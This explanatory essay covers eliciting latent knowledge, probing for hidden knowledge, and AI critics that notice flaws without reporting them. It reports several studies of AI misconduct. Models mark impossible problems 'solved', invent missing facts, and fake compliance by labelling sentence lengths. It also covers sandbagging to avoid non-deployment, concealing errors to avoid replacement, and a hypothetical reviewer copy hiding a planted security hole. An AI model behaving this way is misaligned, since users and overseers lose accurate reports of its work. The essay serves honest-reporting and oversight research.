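*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a more general version of the problem before the critique study. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm uses the model to search for actions leading to futures that look good on camera. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model "knows" about the tampering in the sense that it uses facts about the tampering to make its prediction, but the predicted images do not reveal them. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

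The obvious approach is to train a second model, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the first one believes, using correct answers that people supply wherever they can. *How is the Alignment Research Center trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge?* explains that people are sometimes mistaken. A reporter that predicts what a person would believe will therefore win approval more consistently than one that answers truthfully. Where people judge correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so the training data do not distinguish them. Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when an honest answer matters most.

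Like the reporter, the 2022 critic could do well in training by predicting how labelers would react. It might then leave out a flaw because labelers would not have mentioned it, even if the network contained enough information to describe it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that problems a model cannot put into words may be a core difficulty of alignment, citing the report on latent knowledge.

Christiano and his co-authors wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model may represent a defect in terms that match no human concept, which would be an extreme version of recognizing cats without being able to explain how. ARC limits the goal to "straightforward" questions, whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. In the first round of a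 competition for solutions, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, but the problem remains open.

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that researchers who want to find out what information a model contains usually ask it in some form. This works only if the model's answers reflect that information. To test whether they do, researchers need a measure of the model's knowledge that does not depend on its answers.

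### What counts as knowledge

There is no standard definition of knowledge for language models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes a fact that a model has encoded from one that it knows. A model has encoded a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one context resembling its training text. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, and also when the question is reversed, for instance when asked which book an author wrote instead of who wrote the book. Both tests use only what the model writes, so researchers can apply them to commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect. The paper acknowledges that a model may also reproduce a fact by inference or an educated guess.

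By analogy, a critic that mentions a flaw only once in a hundred critiques has some information about the flaw but does not know about it in the stricter sense. Whether the CD gap amounts to unstated knowledge depends partly on which standard of knowledge one applies.

Other researchers examine the network directly with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations. They run the model on examples whose labels they know, such as true and false statements, and record the activations h at some layer. A linear probe then learns weights w and a constant b so that

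1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations must contain information that is related to truth.

### Facts that a model recognizes but never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to measure what they call hidden knowledge. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. Take every possible pair of one right and one plausible wrong answer to a question. The degree of knowledge is

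K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

When K equals 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact under that scoring method. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, and an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score. Nobody can try every external score, so the researchers compared one internal score, a probe, with three external ones: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked.

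The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. A larger model from another family judged which answers were right, and its accuracy was above 99% when checked against human labels.

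One question put to Gemma asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
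| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones, so Gemma counts as knowing the fact perfectly. That is a generous use of "knowing", because the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%, barely more than "BMW Group".

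The probe beat all three external scores for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's. For example, if the external score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with this advantage would order 70% correctly. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and Gekhman and colleagues could not say why it varied so much.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% after also excluding questions where a sample worded the right answer differently or where the generation probability was 1% or higher. This is much stronger evidence against bad luck in sampling than the eight critiques in the 2022 study.

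Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe for best-of-N selection. A model's most likely answer was right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to sample sets that lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0%. Best-of-N therefore missed many correct answers that the probe would have ranked first, because they never appeared among the samples.

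In this framework, the 2022 study's critiqueability score is an external score, much like the probability of calling an answer correct. The CD gap therefore compares two kinds of output from the same model and does not itself measure hidden knowledge. A closer test of hidden knowledge would take summaries with known flaws that the critic fails to name and check whether a probe can find the flawed sentence.

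### Whether the knowledge is in the model or the probe

A successful probe does not establish that the model knows anything. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes the usual objections. A probe can itself learn to do the task from its input, rely on superficial cues, or find information in the activations that the model never uses.

Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested the probe on separate questions, so it could not have memorized the test answers. They also discuss two ways a probe can learn the wrong thing. If the wrong answers in its training data are ones the model would never give, the probe may learn how likely the model is to give an answer instead of whether the answer is right. If the right answers come mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, the probe may learn to recognize familiar questions. A discriminator that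 separates easy questions from hard ones has the same defect.

To avoid both problems, they trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one it had also generated. This does not entirely remove the first risk, because the right answer was always the model's top choice and the wrong one came from sampling at high temperature, so likelihood still partly separated the two. But a probe that measured only likelihood could not have given the top rank to answers the model never produced. The researchers did not test whether either risk affected their results.

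Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much so-called hidden knowledge is not hidden. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its activations scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

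But the model's output probabilities already contained most of this information. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, but it always answered "yes". When the researchers required a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the model's preference toward "no" for valid and invalid conclusions alike. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to about one percentage point.

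A misplaced dividing line cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues or the CD gap, since both depend on the order of the scores, not on a threshold. But other findings by Villuri and colleagues are more directly relevant to them. When the researchers hid the premises and gave the model only the conclusion, the probe still ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, so much of what it detected was how plausible a sentence sounded. This is another form of the problem of the labeler's style. For invalid conclusions that used the same words in different roles, the figure fell to 59% without the premises but stayed at 92% with them, so the model was also doing some real checking.

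They found a further problem when models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model did. Wrong answers were often obvious fragments. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities and not with visible features, although the short names in their experiment probably offered fewer such clues.

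Villuri and colleagues still allow for some hidden knowledge. On the 82 arguments that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, the probe was right 63% of the time. But the tasks were artificial and the models small, so the size of the remaining gap in current large models is unknown.

### Telling "can't" from "won't"

No one appears to have repeated the *Inside-Out* experiment exactly, but some 2026 studies approach the same question by other means. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the right answer and tests whether the model can finish it, which requires no access to activations. Since any hint might help, it compares the result with a control that supplies the beginning of a wrong answer of the same type, to which the model assigns the same probability. A similar test for critiques might begin the sentence "The answer should mention that the setting is"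 and let the model continue.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. His version presents a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's activations to determine which one it recognizes. Across eight models, this identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% when the models did not know the answer and 25% by chance. Accuracy stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew, but fell to the level for unknown answers when researchers had removed the knowledge through further training.

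This comes close to separating the "can't" from the "don't" in OpenAI's phrase, at least for facts. But the method needs the true answer among the candidates, so a version for critiques would work only for flaws that somebody had already identified. It could show, for example, that a critic had recognized a planted error but left it out of its critique.

*LUMOS* (2026) objects that tests of what models know, whether they use outputs or activations, rarely check what the models saw in training. Without that check, it is hard to tell a remembered fact from a good guess. The check would be less useful for flaws. Training data may explain why a model knows that Steve comes from Minecraft, but it does not contain the omission in a newly written summary. The model has to detect the omission by comparing the summary with the passage. Evidence that models store facts they never state is therefore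 only indirect evidence that they detect flaws they never report.

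## Noticing a flaw and not reporting it

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models mentioned a flaw in one place but not in another, for example in their reasoning but not in their answer, or in their answer but not in the field that a program reads. This is more direct evidence of withholding, where a model detects a flaw but doesn't report it, than a gap between two scores. But a model can withhold a flaw without intending to hide it.

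### Why a model might not report a flaw

Suppose a company asks a model to add up its invoices. The model notices that one invoice appears twice, but it gives a total without mentioning the duplicate.

The answer format may leave no room to report the flaw, for instance if the model has to return a single number. Training may have rewarded finished answers, such as a total, more than questions about problems like the duplicate. The model may also defer to the user, who said she had already checked the invoices. Or it may conceal the duplicate to achieve some goal, such as avoiding replacement, if it entered the invoice twice itself and has read in its instructions that the company replaces models that make such errors.

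Researchers can try to tell these causes apart by changing one circumstance at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The format has no place for the flaw | Add a field for problems | The model reports the flaw there |
| Training rewards a finished answer | Retrain the model so that reporting a real flaw earns as much as answering | The model reports more flaws, even without being told to look for them |
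| The model defers to the user | Attribute the same claim to someone else | The model questions the claim more often |
| The model conceals the flaw to reach an end | Change what the model stands to gain or lose if the flaw comes to light | The model reports the flaw when doing so does not threaten that end |

Adding a field for problems implies that there may be some, so the model may look harder and find flaws it would otherwise have missed. Researchers therefore need evidence that the model had detected the flaw before the change, such as a remark in its reasoning. The causes of not reporting a flaw can also overlap, since a habit of deferring to users may come from training that rewarded agreement.

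The gap between discriminating and critiquing in the 2022 study is weak evidence of concealment. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only to imitate labelers. They did not reward it for getting an answer approved or for keeping a labeler from noticing a flaw, so this training gave it no incentive to hide flaws. Saunders and colleagues called future concerns about misalignment "currently very abstract" and suggested that researchers produce concrete examples of models that learn to mislead their supervisors.

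### Impossible problems marked "solved"

An engineering study from October 2026 illustrates how much can depend on the answer format. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other was physically impossible because one value or assumption had been changed. Two independent numerical methods verified the answers and confirmed that the flawed problems were impossible.

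In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Given the loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 millimeters. The gauge reading in the valid version matches this, but the one in the impossible version shows the same end has moved down by 2.84 millimeters.

The models had to mark each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if the model chose "cannot solve" or left out a required answer.

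OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra rejected the impossible beam problem because the gauge reading contradicted its calculation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the same contradiction but then calculated the answers without the reading and marked the problem "solved". Two older Anthropic models also chose "solved", but neither identified the contradiction. Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the beam's end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading without questioning it.

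Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem but marked the original "solved". The remaining reply, to a problem about a beam, gave numbers that did not fit any possible state of the beam.

An older model, Opus 4.8, failed 23 of the 30 impossible problems. It stated the flaw in eight of those 23 replies, but in five of them it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. This is worse than solving a corrected problem, because the numbers are wrong however the problem is read.

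Two AI models classified the replies without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. No human expert checked the labels. The finding that models had answered corrected versions of the problems is more secure, because Yang and Wang also compared the models' numerical answers with the solutions to those versions. But eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the beam on its bed, where ignoring one gauge reading is an obvious repair, so the pattern may be less common on other kinds of problem.

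These flaws were in the question, so the models did not have to find or admit a mistake of their own. The models also mentioned the flaws in their replies, so an engineer who read the whole reply would have learned of the contradiction, but a program that read only the status would have missed it. In five of the 11 replies with a corrected problem, the correction appeared only in free text, outside the structured part of the answer.

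The available statuses may partly explain this. A model that has repaired a problem and solved it has some reason to choose "solved", and "cannot solve" could mean that a problem is too hard. The open model gpt-oss-120b used it that way, rejecting 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones and each time citing the difficulty of calculating by hand.

#### Adding a "flawed" status

Yang and Wang later retested four Anthropic models. In one version of the test, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws. One model, Sonnet 5, reached a usage limit, so its results cover only 16 pairs.

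| Model | Impossible problems rejected, old status | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" status | Valid problems solved, old status | Valid problems solved, "flawed" status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

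Rejection rose significantly in every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But all the models except Opus 5 solved four or five fewer valid problems. False alarms explain only part of this drop, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected only two valid problems and Sonnet 5.5 rejected none. Sonnet 5.5 did not benefit overall, handling both problems in a pair correctly 26 times with the old status and 25 times with the new one.

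The large increases fit the explanation that models had lacked a suitable place to report the flaw. But the new field probably also prompted them to look for flaws. Opus 4.8 used the new status to reject every impossible problem, although it had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses.

Opus 5's results also varied over time. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 on the retest with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether the model's behavior varied more than the first three runs showed. A single run may therefore give a poor estimate of how often a model notices a flaw without reporting it.

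### Flaws that appear only in the reasoning

When a model returns its reasoning, researchers can check whether a flaw it mentions there also appears in its answer. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) did this for 4,623 recommendation requests that rested on a faulty premise. One user wanted a water bottle compact enough for minimalist backpacking that also held a full gallon. Qwen3.5-Plus noted the contradiction in its reasoning but not in its answer.

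Seven models returned their reasoning, for a total of 31,172 responses. In 6,625 of these, the reasoning detected a faulty premise but the final answer did not mention one. That is about 27% of the responses in which the reasoning detected a faulty premise. The share ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

These figures depend on what counts as detection. Three AI judges, each given a description of the planted flaw, decided by majority vote whether the model had detected it. But they were told to count any statement that the request had a problem or limitation, even if the model had misidentified the flaw. Models often raise doubts in their reasoning and later resolve them, so the judges could count a resolved doubt as a flaw that the model detected but didn't report.

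Chen and colleagues checked the judges against two graduate students, who agreed with the judges about detection in 95% of 500 responses. They also found that models objected to valid requests in only 24 of 4,400 responses. However, both checks appear to have covered only final answers. If models also often raise doubts in their reasoning about valid requests, some of the 6,625 cases were not real detections.

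A model may have good reason to leave a flaw it has correctly detected out of its answer. The share of detected flaws that models left out was highest, at 73%, for requests that lacked necessary information. One user, for example, asked which of two weight benches could support her and her weights, but didn't give the total weight. A model might notice the omission and still decide that recommending the bench with a documented 600-pound limit would help her more than asking a question. Excluding this group of requests, the overall share was about 19%, calculated from the published counts.

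A length limit may also have cut some answers short. In the tenth of responses with the longest reasoning, the reasoning detected a flaw 70% of the time, but the answer did so only 39% of the time. In the tenth with the shortest reasoning, the figures were 69% and 56%. The group with the longest reasoning had a median of 4,855 reasoning tokens, and each response was limited to 6,000 tokens. If that limit included the reasoning, some models may have had little room left to answer.

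#### When the format allows "I don't know"

Models can also fail to report a flaw when the prompt explicitly allows it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models mathematics problems with no answer, many of which lacked a necessary fact. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and explain why if they believed a problem was unsolvable. Most of the models failed to reply this way on more than half of the problems. In some replies, the model invented the missing information, such as a shipping charge of $9.99. In others, it kept reasoning until it reached the token limit.

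To find out whether the models had recognized the flaw, the researchers interrupted them at various points in their reasoning and told them to answer at once. On more than half of the problems where a model had otherwise reached the limit, it now answered "I don't know" at least once. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. But asking this tells the model that the problem has no answer, and repeated interruptions give it many chances to answer "I don't know". The models were also less confident in "I don't know" on the problems they had got wrong, so they may only have suspected a flaw.

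Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward answering. They trained a probe to recognize unanswerable problems from a model's activations and used it to decide when to encourage the model to abstain. Correct abstentions rose from 17% to 61% in one of the weaker models and from 54% to 78% in the best one. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two percentage points in both.

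Training could produce this tendency. If a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Yang and Wang cite this explanation for their own results, along with earlier evidence that models comply with requests they can identify as illogical. They did not design their experiment to test either explanation.

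### Training models to admit flaws

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the conflict between earning a reward for an answer and admitting what is wrong with it. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", a separate report on its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties.

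During training, a reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and can earn a separate one by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, so the letter appeared to follow the instruction. In its confession, it reported that it had not kept to the required lengths.

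OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

Almost all of these failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore mainly helps with flaws a model already recognizes, and does not remove any blind spots the model has about its own work.

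#### Why confessing may be easier than lying

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even if a model learns to trick the reward model about its answers, it is less likely to do the same with its confessions. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, cheating earns more reward on average.

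The calculation is different for the confession, because a model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so, which is much easier than solving the original task. If a false denial would fool the judge 50% of the time, confessing honestly earns more reward as long as it convinces the judge more often than that. As with critiques, the judge only has to check one stated flaw.

OpenAI tested this idea by training a model against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its violations to the same judge.

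The argument is less convincing for flaws that are hard to demonstrate. The judge rewards an account that is well supported by evidence, without having to establish whether the model followed the instructions. This favors honesty when the evidence is easy to produce, but admitting to a subtle bias in a long report may be no more convincing than denying it. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used relatively little computation and data.

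Reading a model's reasoning is another way to discover flaws that its answer leaves out. Barak and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving an AI monitor the model's reasoning, its confession or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession alone than with the reasoning alone, although adding the confession to the reasoning sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a confession may not mention because it reports on broken instructions. But confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning.

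### When silence serves a goal

A critic that shares the goals of the model it reviews may have a reason not to report a flaw. Suppose a model deliberately puts a security hole into a program, and a copy of the model reviews the code. If the hole serves a goal that both copies have, the reviewer may approve the program or report only a minor problem, such as a badly chosen variable name. The copies would not need to communicate, because each could work out what the other was trying to do. Training one model to both write and critique, as in the 2022 study, could give the critic the writer's goals as well as its knowledge.

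The 2022 measurements might not detect a model that omits a known flaw from its critique to protect an answer, because the model could also give that answer a favorable critiqueability score. Its discriminator and its critiques would then fail on the same answers. The gap between them could be close to zero, which would make the model look better on this measure.

There is evidence that models can conceal errors and underperform on purpose, at least in tests designed to provoke this. OpenAI reports that models sometimes hid bad behavior when answering and then admitted it in their confessions. In late 2025, it wrote that it had seen the most concerning behavior, such as scheming (secretly pursuing a goal the developers would not approve of), only in stress tests and adversarial evaluations. A model that hides a shortcut may have learned only that the result earns a higher reward, so hiding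 it does not by itself show that the model has a longer-term goal.

One test discussed by Barak and colleagues comes closer to concealment in pursuit of a goal. The model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, and it sometimes deliberately submits wrong answers. This behavior, known as sandbagging, is strategic if the wrong answers depend on the stated consequence.

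Confession training seemed to make the reports less complete on this test, although it improved them on most others. When Barak and colleagues read the confessions, they found most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. A developer who read such a confession would know the score was unreliable, but might mistake a deliberate choice for a lack of ability.

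These models reported on their own answers and earned a reward for honesty. A critic that could help another copy's answer win approval by not reporting a flaw would have different incentives, so the success of confessions does not show that such a critic would be honest.

### Rewarding critics for verified flaws

Developers can give a critic a reason to speak up by rewarding it for each flaw that a checker confirms. Suppose a confirmed complaint earns b points, a rejected one costs c points, and silence earns nothing. If the checker confirms a particular complaint with probability p, making it pays off on average when

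p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c).

If the reward and penalty are equal, the critic should report flaws that the checker is more than 50% likely to confirm. If the penalty is a quarter of the reward, the threshold falls to 20%. A low penalty therefore leads the critic to report suspected flaws it might otherwise omit, but it also encourages the false alarms and trivial complaints seen in critics trained by reinforcement learning.

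The critic's reward also has to be separate from the answer's. Suppose a model earns one point when its answer is approved and half a point when it reports a real flaw that leads to rejection. If training adds these rewards together, the model scores higher by not reporting the flaw. OpenAI avoids this problem by letting an answer keep its reward whatever the model confesses, so confessions used this way reveal bad behavior but don't discourage it.

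Critiques that guide training have to lower the reward for bad answers, so they can't be free of consequences. But developers can use the answer's reward to train only the answering behavior and the critic's reward to train only the critiques, so that the critic gains nothing in training from an answer's success. The critic may still be dishonest if the model has acquired a goal that depends on what happens to the answer after training.

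The method also depends on how well people can check the critiques. If they can't confirm a real flaw even after reading the critique, the critic learns not to report flaws like it. If they accept persuasive but false complaints, the critic learns to make more of them.

Planted flaws make checking easier, but a critic can learn from them to leave out other kinds of flaws, as happened with CriticGPT. A critic that can tell a test from ordinary use could also report every flaw it notices during the test and withhold flaws later.

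Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes tries it, so it cannot teach a critic to report a kind of flaw that the critic never mentions during training. Developers may not notice the omission. Critics trained differently could find the flaws that the first critic left out, provided they do not share its goals or blind spots. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to confessions: a model may answer honestly when asked about a particular kind of misbehavior, but developers may not know what else to ask about.
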